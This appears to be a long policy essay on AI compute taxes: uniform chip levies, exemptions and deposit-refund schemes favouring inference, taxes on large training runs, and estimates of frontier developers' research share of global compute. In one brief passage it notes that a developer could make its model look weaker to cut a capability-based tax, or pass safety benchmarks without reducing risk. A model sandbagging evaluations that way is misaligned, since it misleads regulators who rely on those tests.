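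Outside money weakens the loop further. If investors give the same developer another $30 billion for research, the levy's direct effect is still a 17% cut. But the $4 billion is a smaller part of the budget, so research compute falls by 22% instead of 28% if the developer absorbs the tax on serving. If investors also replace the missing $4 billion, taxing serving has no effect on research. Google can pay for training out of its advertising business, whatever it earns from Gemini. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) expected in June that by the end of 2026 the largest data center companies would be spending more on new equipment and buildings than their operations bring in. Companies in that position must already be using savings or outside financing for some of their spending.

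Investors fund AI developers because they expect customers to pay them back, and You and Bye include investment motivated by revenue in their loop. A permanent levy would lower investors' expected profits, so it might also shrink outside funding. However, investors are betting on very large returns. In a deliberately naive exercise, You and Bye calculate that if revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. An investor who believes even a small part of that won't lose interest because computing costs 20% more.

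Serving customers also competes with research for chips. The AI Futures Project's proposal to reserve a minimum share of compute for outside customers relies on this competition. A fall in serving may therefore free some chips for research this year, although it leaves the developer with less money for chips next year. People who want an immediate slowdown may prefer more serving for this reason.

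Even if the loop works as well as its supporters hope, the government could get the same result without taxing users. In the first version of the example, a levy on all the developer's computing cut its research compute by 28%. A tax on research compute alone would do the same if it raised the price by 38% instead of 20%. The loop is therefore a good reason to tax serving only if officials can't tell research from serving, or can't raise the rate on research for some other reason. It also applies only to serving that earns money for frontier developers. A bank that runs a freely available model on its own chips pays a frontier developer nothing, so taxing those chips doesn't reduce a frontier training budget.

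### Misuse when a model runs

Some harm happens only when someone uses a model. For example, a criminal can use a model to find flaws in a company's software and write code to exploit them. A tax on the next training run does nothing to stop that attack, because the model is already trained. And if a developer publishes a model's parameters or a thief steals them, anyone with suitable chips can run the model without the developer's permission.

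Ord points out that if a model needs a lot of inference to perform well, stealing it saves only the cost of training, and the thief still has to pay the much larger cost of running it at scale. Publishing the parameters becomes less dangerous for the same reason. A chip tax raises the cost of running a model wherever it came from, which a tax on training can't do. This is a reason to tax everyone's inference, including that of people with no connection to a frontier developer.

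Most inference is ordinary work, so a tax aimed at the few people who misuse AI would also charge everyone else. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* estimates that, by May 2026, 80.6% of individual Codex users had given it a task that would take a person more than half an hour. Few of those tasks are likely to have been crimes, though OpenAI didn't measure misuse.

The levy would also be far too high for inference, on some plausible numbers. If one hour of inference in 10,000 is harmful and does $1,000 of damage, the average harm is 10 cents an hour. But the best rate depends on how many harmful hours the tax prevents, and criminals have good reason to pay. An attack that takes 1,000 hours of chip time would cost about $410 more under the 25% levy, which is little compared with a large ransom. Some criminals would use stolen accounts and pay nothing. If criminals cut back only a tenth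 as readily as other users, the best rate for this harm is about one cent an hour, and the levy's $0.41 is about forty times that. Companies that use AI to find and fix flaws in their own software would also pay the full $0.41.

Measures that single out harmful use do better than a tax. *Beyond Training* sorts such measures for inference into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how close each is to being ready. For example, a provider can refuse a request or close an account, which doesn't affect its other customers unless it makes a mistake. It can't do this when attackers run a copied model on their own machines. Those attackers would pay the tax if they bought new chips, but at the same $0.41 an hour as everyone else.

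## The view that training should be taxed and inference relieved

Supporters of the third view would tax frontier training and tax inference less or not at all, rather than charge everyone the same $0.41 an hour.

### The principle of targeting

Economists have a general argument for this view, called the principle of targeting. A corrective tax works best on the harmful act itself, because a tax on something that harmless activities also use discourages those activities too. Costinot and Werning (2026), in *Should We Tax Trade?*, apply the principle to tariffs. Suppose a country wants more cars made at home because other local firms learn from the carmakers. A tariff on foreign cars achieves that, but it also raises the price of cars, so some people who should have bought one don't. A subsidy for making cars at home increases production without raising the price.

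The same reasoning applies to chips. If the government already charges frontier training a tax of T dollars an hour, the chip levy has only the remaining harm to correct, and the best levy becomes:

t = (a × (H − T) + b × h) ÷ (a + b)

As before, H and h are the hourly harms from training and inference, and a and b measure how strongly training and inference respond to the chip tax. If inference is harmless and T equals the full harm from training, the best chip tax is zero.

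In the earlier example with invented numbers, only training does harm, at $2 an hour. The best uniform tax, $0.50 an hour, removes 500,000 hours of training and 1.5 million hours of inference. It prevents $1 million of harm and costs users $500,000 in lost value, for a net gain of $500,000. A $2 tax on training alone removes 2 million hours of training. It prevents $4 million of harm and costs users $2 million, for a net gain of $2 million, four times as large.

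A targeted tax can still apply to inference. If an hour of inference did $0.50 of harm, the government would charge $0.50 for it and $2 for an hour of training.

Faivre and Cen similarly favor taxing use when harm grows with use. When the harm comes from "the mere fact that a large model is being trained", they think a tax further upstream may work better. But Costinot and Werning accept that governments often lack such precise instruments, and that a tariff may then be a flawed but practical substitute. A uniform chip levy would be a similar substitute if officials couldn't tell training from inference.

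At least four tax designs could favor inference. To compare them, suppose a company buys 10,000 accelerators at $40,000 each, or $400 million. Over four years it uses 30% of their working time for training and 70% for serving customers. An ordinary 25% levy would cost it $100 million, or about $0.41 per hour over 245 million hours of work.

### An exemption at purchase

Under the first design, the company signs a declaration that 7,000 of the chips are for inference, and the seller leaves the tax off those. The company pays $30 million on the other 3,000 when they arrive. A bank that wants chips only to answer customers' questions declares all of them to be for inference and pays no tax.

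The evidence is the company's promise about how it will use the chips over the next four years. The company might make that promise honestly and then, a year later, move 2,000 chips from inference to training because a rival has released a better model. Those chips have three-quarters of their lives left, so a fair law would now charge $15 million on them. Officials would have to find out about the switch to collect the tax.

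Exempting whole chips also works badly for clusters that do both training and inference. Some companies may serve customers by day and train at night on the same machines. If the law classified each chip by its main use, all 10,000 chips could qualify as inference chips, and the company would pay no tax on 73.5 million hours of training.

Albrecht objects to any exemption on political grounds. He expects that once a compute tax has one, companies will lobby for more, perhaps for medical AI, climate modeling or national security.

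### A deposit with a refund for inference

With a rebate, the company instead pays $100 million when it buys the chips and gets money back as it shows that it has used them for inference. This is a deposit-refund scheme, like the deposit on a bottle. *Deposit-Refund Systems in Practice and Theory* (2011) mentions similar schemes for car batteries, motor oil and tires.

*Two Generalizations of a Deposit-Refund System* (Fullerton and Wolverton, 2000) shows that a deposit-refund system can have exactly the same effect as a tax on the harmful act. With waste, for example, a tax on dumping would be ideal but is hard to enforce, because people can dump at night, unseen. The government can instead tax the product when people buy it and pay for waste that reaches a landfill or recycling plant. Anyone who dumps the waste loses that payment, which deters dumping as much as a tax would.

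The company would lose the refund on any hour of chip use that it couldn't show was inference, so officials would never have to prove that someone had trained a model. In *The Case for a Two-Part Instrument*, Fullerton and Wolverton add that a tax combined with a subsidy may be easier to enact and enforce than a direct tax on the harm.

In the example, the levy comes to $6.25 million for each quarter of the chips' four-year life. If the company shows that 70% of a quarter's work was inference, it gets back about $4.4 million. At that share, it gets back $70 million over four years and pays a net $30 million in tax. The refund should depend on the share of work that was inference, because a fixed refund of $0.41 an hour could exceed the tax. An owner who did only inference and kept each chip busy 90% of the time, instead of the assumed 70%, would collect almost $12,900 on a $10,000 levy.

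The company also has to wait for its money. At 8% interest, $70 million paid in quarterly installments is worth about $60 million on the day of purchase, so serving would still bear a cost of about $10 million unless the government paid interest.

The wait for refunds matters more at higher rates. To charge $2 for an hour of training, the government would need a deposit of $49,000 on a $40,000 chip. The company would pay $490 million on top of the $400 million price and get $343 million back over four years. A large developer might manage that, but a small company that only serves customers might not be able to borrow enough.

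The data center's owner would probably claim the refund, since its customers couldn't easily document which chips had done their work. Competition should then lead cloud companies to pass much of the money on through lower prices for inference. The owners may already have some of the evidence they need, as Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) note in *Position* that large cloud companies record the type of work they run, such as inference or pretraining.

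Fullerton and Wolverton also consider an industry with several pollutants. The government can base the deposit on the worst one and refund part of it for the less harmful ones. With chips, it could likewise keep the whole deposit on frontier training, return most of it when a hospital trains a small model, and return all of it for inference. Trade complicates the scheme because the government has to collect the deposit on imports and decide whether to refund it on exports. A generous refund also invites fraud, since people might steal waste to claim the payment and chip owners might report training as inference.

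### Rates that depend on the hardware

Officials could base the tax on the hardware rather than on what the chips are used for. Large training runs need thousands of tightly connected chips and inference doesn't, so officials could tax clusters of that kind at the full rate and charge little or nothing on small groups of chips, or on chips designed mainly for inference. The owner would pay when the chips are installed, and inspectors could check the equipment.

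If the company connects all 10,000 chips in one cluster, it pays $100 million, of which $70 million falls on serving. If it connects 3,000 and divides the rest into small groups, it pays $30 million. The second arrangement also makes it harder to use all 10,000 chips for one training run later, which someone worried about frontier models would see as a benefit.

The weakness is that some of the work of building a model also suits small groups of chips. For example, a developer could generate most of its reinforcement learning rollouts on lightly taxed hardware.

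Two recent proposals treat some data centers differently from others, though neither aims to separate training from inference. The Tax Foundation says Senator Ron Wyden's plan would exempt corporate IT departments, "small" data centers, "internet infrastructure", and data centers from before 2024, except those of the largest companies. It complains that Wyden doesn't define internet infrastructure and that Senator Mark Warner's bill sets a 20% AI threshold without explaining how to calculate it.

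### A tax on large training runs

The fourth design taxes training runs above a certain size instead of chips. The developer pays after the run, whether it owns or rents the chips. The evidence for the run's size is a record of how many chips the developer used, for how long and how intensively.

New York's RAISE Act, a transparency law for AI developers, offers a possible threshold. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If each of the 10,000 chips performed 400 trillion operations a second, they would need about 290 days of nonstop training to reach that number. All the training in the example totals only slightly more over four years. The company would almost certainly divide that training among many models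 and experiments, so it would owe nothing.

The developer in the earlier example, using 100,000 chips for ninety days, would perform about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At $0.41 per chip-hour, it would owe $88 million if the tax covered the whole run and about $60 million if it covered only the part above the threshold. Taxing the whole run would lead some developers to stop just short of the threshold, because crossing it would trigger a bill of about $28 million. If only the excess were taxed, the bill would rise gradually from zero.

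Taxing training only above a size threshold protects small companies. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on all training could lead ordinary businesses to use a model as it comes instead of adapting it to their needs. But they also call size thresholds "brittle" and expect companies to restructure to stay below them.

Gordon and Patel observe that the tax base shrinks as training becomes more efficient. Their concern is revenue, but this is also a problem if the aim is to reduce risk. A developer that trains an equally capable model with half the operations pays less than half the tax on the excess, though the model may be just as dangerous.

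Here is what the 10,000-chip purchase would cost under each design:

| Design | Who pays | At purchase or installation | Later | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Chip buyer | $30 million | More if serving chips move to training | Buyer's declaration |
| Refund for inference | Chip buyer | $100 million | $70 million returned | Records of inference |
| Rates by cluster | Chip owner | $30 million or $100 million | More if the owner connects more chips | Inspection of hardware |
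| Tax on large runs | Model developer | Nothing | Probably nothing | Records of training |

The first two designs tax all training, including that of small models that pose little danger. Only the last targets the largest runs, and it requires the most information about what developers do.

### Recent proposals

No proposal from 2025 or 2026 appears to set out in detail a tax on individual training runs or a chip levy with a refund for inference. The progressive tax on research compute in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* has a similar aim, but it would apply to a company's total research and development.

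Most recent proposals would tax something else. Irwin and colleagues, like Korinek and Lockwood, would tax tokens sold to final users but exempt business customers. Irwin and colleagues would also consider combining this with a tax on arithmetic operations, which may be easier to audit.

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 that would impose a one-time tax equal to half of a large AI company's stock. A training compute threshold helps define which companies the bill covers, as Leddy explains in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. A company that had already paid would owe nothing extra for its next training run.

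The closest existing law to a training tax may be a charge in the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that frontier-model developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue must help pay for a new state oversight office. The charge depends partly on having trained a very large model, but it is meant to fund the office, not to discourage training.

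### The data tax of 2023

The most detailed formula for taxing training comes from an earlier paper, *Data Taxation*, which Sammet and Wale wrote in 2023 for an AI governance hackathon. They wanted to slow progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. At the time, they saw training ever larger networks on ever more text as the most promising route to AGI.

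A simple tax on data would have hit the wrong projects. Medical imaging and genomics use huge datasets, often with small models. Sammet and Wale therefore multiplied the amount of data by the number of parameters:

fee = rate × parameters × bytes of training data − threshold

If the result is negative, the fee is zero. The rate can differ between text, images and other kinds of data. The threshold exempts small projects, and officials would adjust the rate and the threshold over time.

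To illustrate the formula, Sammet and Wale set the threshold at zero and chose a rate at which ChatGPT would owe $1 billion. They assumed 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of text, which gives a rate of about $1.27 × 10<sup>−16</sup> per parameter per byte. At the same rate, a model that detects skin cancer in photographs, with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of training data, would owe 73 cents. The $1 billion was about 200 times what they thought ChatGPT's training run had cost, so the tax would be closer to a ban than to a price for harm.

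The 45 terabytes seems to include text that OpenAI collected and then mostly filtered out. The 240 billion tokens that Faivre and Cen give for GPT-3 would take up only about one terabyte. Charging for that amount instead would cut the fee from $1 billion to roughly $20 million, so lawmakers would have to specify whether the fee applies to the data a company gathers or the data it trains on.

The formula is close to a tax on pretraining computation, which also depends on parameters times tokens. But running a dataset through the model twice doubles the computation without changing the dataset's size. The formula fits reinforcement learning even less well, because a few megabytes of programming problems can lead to an enormous number of rollouts, and a fee based on the size of the original dataset would miss nearly all of that computation. Data is now a poor proxy for the scale of training,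 though it may have looked like a reasonable one in 2023.

The formula's treatment of divided training runs is still useful. Suppose a developer tries to avoid the $1 billion fee by training the same model in ten stages, each with a tenth of the data. With no threshold, each stage costs $100 million and the total is still $1 billion, because the fee is proportional to the amount of data. If the fee grew with the square of the data, each stage would cost $10 million and the developer would save $900 million, unless officials added the stages together.

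With a threshold, a developer could reduce even a linear fee by splitting training into stages. If the formula subtracted $100 million from each of the ten stages, the developer would pay nothing. Sammet and Wale therefore require each model to carry a record of its earlier training. At every stage, officials calculate the fee on all the training so far and subtract the fee on the earlier training. The first stage is then free and the developer owes $100 million for each of the other nine, or $900 million in total, the same as for a single run. This method also works when a company continues training someone else's model.

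One reader suggested that developers could also avoid the tax by training several smaller models and combining them. Under a linear fee, this would save little if each model trained on all the data. Ten models, each with a tenth of the parameters, would together owe the same $1 billion unless each one fell below the threshold. Sammet and Wale also doubted that a developer could build an AGI-level system by combining smaller models.

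### When the first model does most of the harm

A linear fee does not address the earlier objection that the first company to reach a new level of capability adds the most risk. James Lester raised this objection in the comments on *Data Taxation*, arguing that once a stronger model exists, charging $1 billion for another model like ChatGPT makes no difference to the risk.

Suppose company A trains the first model at a new level of capability and adds $10 billion of expected harm. Company B trains a similar model six months later and adds $1 billion. Both would pay the same fee if it were based on parameters and data, so a fee that matched the harm A added would be ten times too high for B.

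One possible answer is a rate that rises with the size of the run, which would help if a run ten times as large did more than ten times the harm. But A and B have runs of equal size, so they would still pay the same under any fixed schedule. The schedule would also go out of date. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year, as Ord's figure for 2020 to 2024 suggests, companies well behind the frontier would soon pay the top rate.

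Sammet and Wale warned that a steeply rising fee could also fail if officials overestimated how large a dangerous model must be. Suppose officials believe that AGI needs a certain number of parameters and set the fee for a model of that size at $1 trillion, but someone then discovers how to build it with half as many. A linear fee would fall to $500 billion, which is still unaffordable, while a steep enough fee might fall to $1 million. Officials don't know the size of a dangerous model precisely enough to prevent this. A steep fee also rewards companies for dividing a training run into parts, so it depends more on accurate training records.

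Lester suggested basing the fee on the current leader instead. For example, he proposed charging for models with at least 30% as many parameters as the leading one, in proportion to their parameters above that level. Suppose the leader has 1 trillion parameters, so the threshold is 300 billion. If A trains a model with 2 trillion, it pays on 1.7 trillion. The threshold then rises to 600 billion, and B pays on 1.4 trillion for a model of the same size. B's fee is only 18% lower than A's, although B does a tenth of the harm. Setting the threshold at the leader's full size would work better in this case, since A would pay on 1 trillion parameters and B on none.

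That rule would give companies a reason to let someone else go first, which might slow frontier development. But once A went ahead, its larger model would reduce the tax on everyone else. Parameter count is also a poor measure of how far ahead a model is. In a proposal about compensating the public for training data, Vincent suggests a tax rate that depends on a model's capability. Officials would then have to test every model, and a developer could lower its tax by making its model look weaker than it is. Faivre and Cen similarly worry that if models that do well on safety benchmarks were exempt from tax, companies might pass the tests without reducing the risk much.

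It also isn't clear that followers do so little harm. Lester calls that claim an intuition and says he might change his mind. A company close behind the leader may push the leader to hurry, and it creates another powerful model that criminals could steal or misuse. If B's harm were $8 billion instead of $1 billion, charging both companies the same would be a much smaller mistake.

Lester would rather require companies to get permission from an international body before training a model beyond a certain level. He thinks a tax suits a problem like carbon emissions, with billions of polluters whom no regulator could supervise one by one. He estimates that fewer than five companies have a realistic chance of building AGI first, and that perhaps twenty could noticeably advance AI. A regulator could deal with that many individually. It would still have to judge how capable each planned model was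 likely to be, but it wouldn't have to put a dollar value on the harm.

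## How much AI compute trains frontier models

The earlier examples used invented numbers of hours for training and inference. Most of the real figures are outside estimates, because AI companies rarely publish how many chips they use or what they use them for. These estimates suggest that about a fifth of a worldwide chip tax would fall on frontier developers' research, and perhaps a twentieth on the training runs that produce finished models.

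### Chips at the five largest developers

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, judged by how many simple calculations it can do per second. Nvidia's newer GB200 counts as about 2.5 and Amazon's Trainium2 as about two-thirds. In September 2026, Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published estimates of what five developers had in December 2025:

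| Developer | Median (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Where the estimate starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | OpenAI's own figure for its electrical power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
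| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Company statements about two data centers |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. They include everything the developers have available for research, training and serving, even idle chips.

OpenAI put its data center capacity at 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025. Epoch AI, in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), estimates how many chips this power runs by assuming that OpenAI bought the same mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time. An H100 draws about 1,450 watts, including its share of the surrounding equipment, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. It runs only about 480 GB200s, but those have the capacity of about 1,210 H100s, so the estimate depends a good deal on the mix. As a check, Epoch AI divided the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 by rental prices and got the equivalent of 1.64 million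 H100s, close to the estimate from power.

The Anthropic estimate is weaker. Its power figure, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had a reason to make a rival look small. The memo puts Anthropic's power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the gap.

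Nobody outside Google and Meta knows how much of each company's computing goes to its AI lab. Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents running. Roughly half served its cloud division, which rents chips to other companies but also runs Google's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI guessed that Google DeepMind accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, or 46% overall. Meta uses a lot of its computing to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI assigned about half of Meta's computing to the AI lab and called that figure "vibe-sy".

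Some of these errors should cancel out. If they are independent, the total for the five developers is probably between about 5.2 and 7.5 million.

The world total is also uncertain, because some of the chips sold were still in transit or waiting for installation. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were running if a chip takes one quarter to go from sale to use, and about 12 million if it takes two. The five developers had 38% of the world's AI computing if 16 million were running.

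The other 10 million or so belonged to a mixed group. Epoch AI didn't attempt a full breakdown, but it lists smaller language model developers, companies running open-weight models, recommender systems, image and video generators, biology, and robotics. Some of these users, such as a bank or a hospital, may do only inference, but others also train models. Meta, for example, trains its recommender systems on thousands of GPUs. So the 62% of computing outside the five developers can't all be counted as inference, and no source gives a reliable split between inference and training.

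Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on chips that Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI probably leaves out. At the high end, counting these chips would raise OpenAI's total by a quarter and the five developers' share of the world's computing from 38% to 41%. All of the added computing would be used to serve models.

### How the developers divide their chips

OpenAI spent roughly $8 billion, about half of its 2025 computing budget, on research and development. That corresponds to around 900,000 H100-equivalents. The other half went to inference for its roughly one billion users. The research share was higher in 2024.

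Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic relies on reports in *The Information*, a technology news outlet. Anthropic expected to spend $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025. Epoch AI derived the inference figure, $2.7 billion, from Anthropic's expected revenue of $4.5 billion and gross margin of 40%. That margin means that providing the service would cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue, and Epoch AI treated all of that cost as computing. The resulting split is 60% for research and 40% for inference, which Epoch AI calls somewhat speculative.

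Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public provides better evidence. It lists $8.945 billion in computing and infrastructure expense for the first half of the year, on revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of the expense went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, as Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The split is an estimate, but it is more trustworthy than a leaked projection because companies can be sued for misleading investors in such a filing.

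The filing implies that serving cost Anthropic less than $3 billion, or under 19 cents for each dollar of revenue, compared with 60 cents in the 2025 figures. Serving may have become much more profitable, but the 60 cents may also include costs other than computing, such as the share of revenue Anthropic gives to cloud companies that sell its models. If so, the true inference share in 2025 was below 40%, and it has fallen less since then than it appears.

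Even the filing's figures may be out of date. Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, more than in the whole first half, according to Sacra, an investment research company. About $5 billion of that quarter's computing was short-term capacity at higher prices, which Anthropic might have needed for customers, for a training run or for both.

The other large developers have disclosed less. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports what it spends on shared AI research, and Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that DeepMind used about 1 million H100-equivalents for research, or 63% of its estimated total. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis suggests DeepMind's training takes about 40% of Google's computing. That would be almost 1.4 million H100-equivalents and would leave little for running Gemini, so one of these estimates is probably wrong. In 2025, SpaceX's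 spending on infrastructure and cloud computing for AI rose by $1.44 billion for research and by $412 million for products, including the social network X. Research therefore took 78% of the increase, though these figures exclude the cost of the GPUs SpaceX owns.

Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. Their figures are among the most reliable, and they lean even more heavily toward research:

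| Developer | Period | Research | Serving | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | About half | About half | Reported spending |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 60% | 40% | Press reports |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | More than half | Less than a third | Securities filing |
| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | 79% | 21% | Securities filing |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | 95% | 5% | Securities filing |

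Z.ai's 95% is probably so high because a young developer has to train a model before it has many customers. MiniMax and Z.ai together spent about $325 million on research computing in these periods, compared with OpenAI's $8 billion. Someone who worries that followers push the leaders to hurry could therefore count both companies as frontier developers without changing the totals much.

All of these percentages are shares of spending, but the levy would fall on chips. Shares of spending could differ from shares of chips if, for example, a developer trains on the newest chips and serves customers on older, cheaper ones. The percentages also cover a whole year or half-year, while Epoch AI's chip counts are for the last day of 2025.

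### Experiments and final training runs

Research computing includes far more than the run that produces a finished model. Developers train many small models to test changes in data or method. They also generate training data and abandon some large runs that go badly. Epoch AI estimated in earlier work that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to such experiments rather than final training runs. Other AI labs show the same pattern.

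The largest training run Meta disclosed in 2025 used 32,000 H100s to train Llama 4 Behemoth, a model it never released. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Meta's AI lab had 248,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. The run would have occupied about an eighth of that capacity while it lasted, or between a fifteenth and a quarter across Epoch AI's whole range.

Whether experiments belong in the count depends on the levy's purpose. Someone who wants to slow frontier development would normally include them, because a developer that can afford fewer experiments will discover fewer improvements. The tax on large training runs described earlier would miss most of this activity, since each experiment is far below the threshold, but a chip levy would cover it. The count also includes work in which models run with fixed parameters, such as generating rollouts, though whether the law should call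 that training is a separate question.

### The share of the levy

Suppose that every country collects the levy, that it is proportional to computing capacity, and that users pay it in proportion to the capacity they have. If half of the five developers' computing is research, the share that falls on frontier research is:

6.1 million ÷ 16 million × ½ ≈ 19%

About $19 of every $100 the tax collects comes from frontier developers' research, $19 from the same developers serving their models, and $62 from everyone else. If OpenAI's 2024 pattern still holds, final training runs use less than half of research compute, so they account for less than $10. They account for about $5 if they use an eighth of a developer's total compute, as Behemoth's training run did at Meta.

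Most of the inputs could be wrong by a large amount. Here is how the 19% changes when one of them changes and the others stay the same:

| Assumption | Levy falling on frontier research |
|---|---|
| 16 million H100-equivalents running, half of developers' computing for research | 19% |
| 12 million running | 26% |
| All 20 million sold chips running | 15% |
| Two-thirds of developers' computing for research | 26% |
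| One-third for research | 13% |
| Developers have 5.2 million | 16% |
| Developers have 7.5 million | 23% |

The estimate of research's share of the world's AI computing is highest, at 34%, if 12 million H100-equivalents are running worldwide and developers use two-thirds of theirs for research. It falls to 10% if 20 million are running and developers use one-third of theirs for research. The evidence on individual developers points slightly above the middle. If OpenAI used 900,000 H100-equivalents for research, DeepMind 1 million, Anthropic 60% of its chips, SpaceXAI 78% and Meta half, the total would be 3.6 million, or 22% of the world's computing.

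A levy collected only in the United States would fall more heavily on frontier research. Epoch AI found from trade data and other records that about 72% of the world's AI computing since 2022 has ended up there. If all five developers kept all their chips in the country, their research would bear about 27% of the levy. The true figure would be somewhat lower because Google has data centers on several continents.

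What each developer pays also depends on whether the levy is a flat amount per chip or a percentage of the price. A flat levy of $10,000 per chip would come to about $4,000 per H100-equivalent for a GB200 and about $15,000 for the weaker Trainium2. Trainium2 chips drew roughly half of the power in Anthropic's data centers at the end of 2025, so Anthropic would pay much more than OpenAI for the same capacity. If the levy were a percentage of the price, developers that use cheaper chips would pay less. Google, for example, doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin on its TPUs.

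These shares also give a first estimate of the best tax rate. If a price rise cut every use of chips by the same percentage, the weights in the earlier formula would equal the shares of chip time. If each hour of frontier research did $2 of harm and other uses did none, the best single rate would then be 19% of $2, or about $0.38 an hour, close to the $0.41 from a 25% levy. If only the final runs did harm, it would be about $0.10. But some users may respond much more than others to higher prices, so a use that accounts for a fifth of the chips could account for much more or much less than a fifth of the reduction.

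Opponents of the levy can say that about four-fifths of the revenue would come from something other than frontier research, but not that all of this would come from useful deployment, because the other users train models too. The only compute that these figures show going to inference is the 19% that the five developers use for serving and similar work, which is as large as the share they use for research.

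### New chips and old chips

A tax that began in 2027 would apply only to chips bought from then on, not to the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. Frontier developers get a larger share of new chips than they have of existing ones.

Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2024 add up to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents for the same five developers, so they gained about 4.7 million in 2025. The world's stock roughly tripled that year, from perhaps 5.3 million to 16 million, a gain of 10.7 million. The five developers therefore took roughly 44% of the new capacity. If half of their share went to research, about 22% of a levy on the chips added in 2025 would have fallen on frontier research, compared with 19% of a levy on the existing stock.

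OpenAI and Anthropic had 18% of the chips running at the end of 2025, and their share has probably risen since. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected each company's computing to grow about fourfold during the year and the world total to grow about threefold. At those rates, the two companies would take more than a quarter of the capacity added in 2026. Later data mostly fits this forecast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Spending isn't the same as capacity, though, and Anthropic's third-quarter bill included a lot of expensive short-term computing.

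Two frontier developers can't grow faster than the whole industry forever. In a deliberately naive example from Epoch AI, they start with 20% of the world's computing and grow a third faster than the total. They reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% in five, after which they could grow only as fast as chip production. With an 80% share, they would bear most of a chip tax, and if half of their computing were still research, about 40% of the tax would fall on frontier research.

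Tax records wouldn't show how much computing goes to training frontier models, because they would list who bought the chips, not who uses them or for what. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so those five companies would owe most of the tax. Owners can also change what they do with their chips. xAI built the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis for its own models, and a tax record from 2024 would show only that xAI had bought the chips. SpaceX later acquired xAI, and in May 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month.

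### Whether inference is taking a larger share

People often say that AI computing is moving from training to inference. If that is true of frontier developers, a shrinking share of a chip tax will fall on training, which the tax is meant to slow.

The companies' own figures don't show a clear trend. Inference's share of OpenAI's computing rose from less than half in 2024 to about half in 2025. At Anthropic, the share seems to have fallen from about 40% in 2025 to less than a third in the first half of 2026, although revenue was growing very quickly. These figures cover only two companies, with different accounting and only two periods for each, which is too little evidence to tell which way the industry as a whole is heading.

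The world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times, according to *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026). These figures aren't evidence for the shift, because they measure what chips can do rather than how they are used. To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and large models also need chips to exchange data with one another. New chips have improved faster at these tasks than at arithmetic, so Li built an index that includes memory and communication as well as calculations per second (*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, 2026).

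Suppose a developer uses half of its chips for inference in both years. If its chips improve in line with Li's figures, it can do 4.6 times as much inference at the end as at the start, but inference still uses half of the chips and bears half of the levy. The developer might instead use fewer chips for inference because each one does more, or it might need more because cheaper tokens attract so many customers. Li's result concerns what the hardware could do, so it doesn't show which of these happened.

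Demand may well push developers toward more serving. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) argues that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. By May 2026, GPU rental prices had already risen about 30% that year. Developers could meet the demand by moving chips from research to serving. They could also raise prices, limit customers' use or rent more chips, as Anthropic did, none of which requires cutting research.

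Market researchers are more confident, but they disagree by almost a decade about when inference passes training:

| Forecaster | What it measures | When inference passes training |
|---|---|---|
| Futurum | Spending on AI platform infrastructure | 2025 |
| McKinsey | Computing in AI data centers | By 2030 |
| ABI Research | Capacity that cloud customers use for AI | By 2033 |

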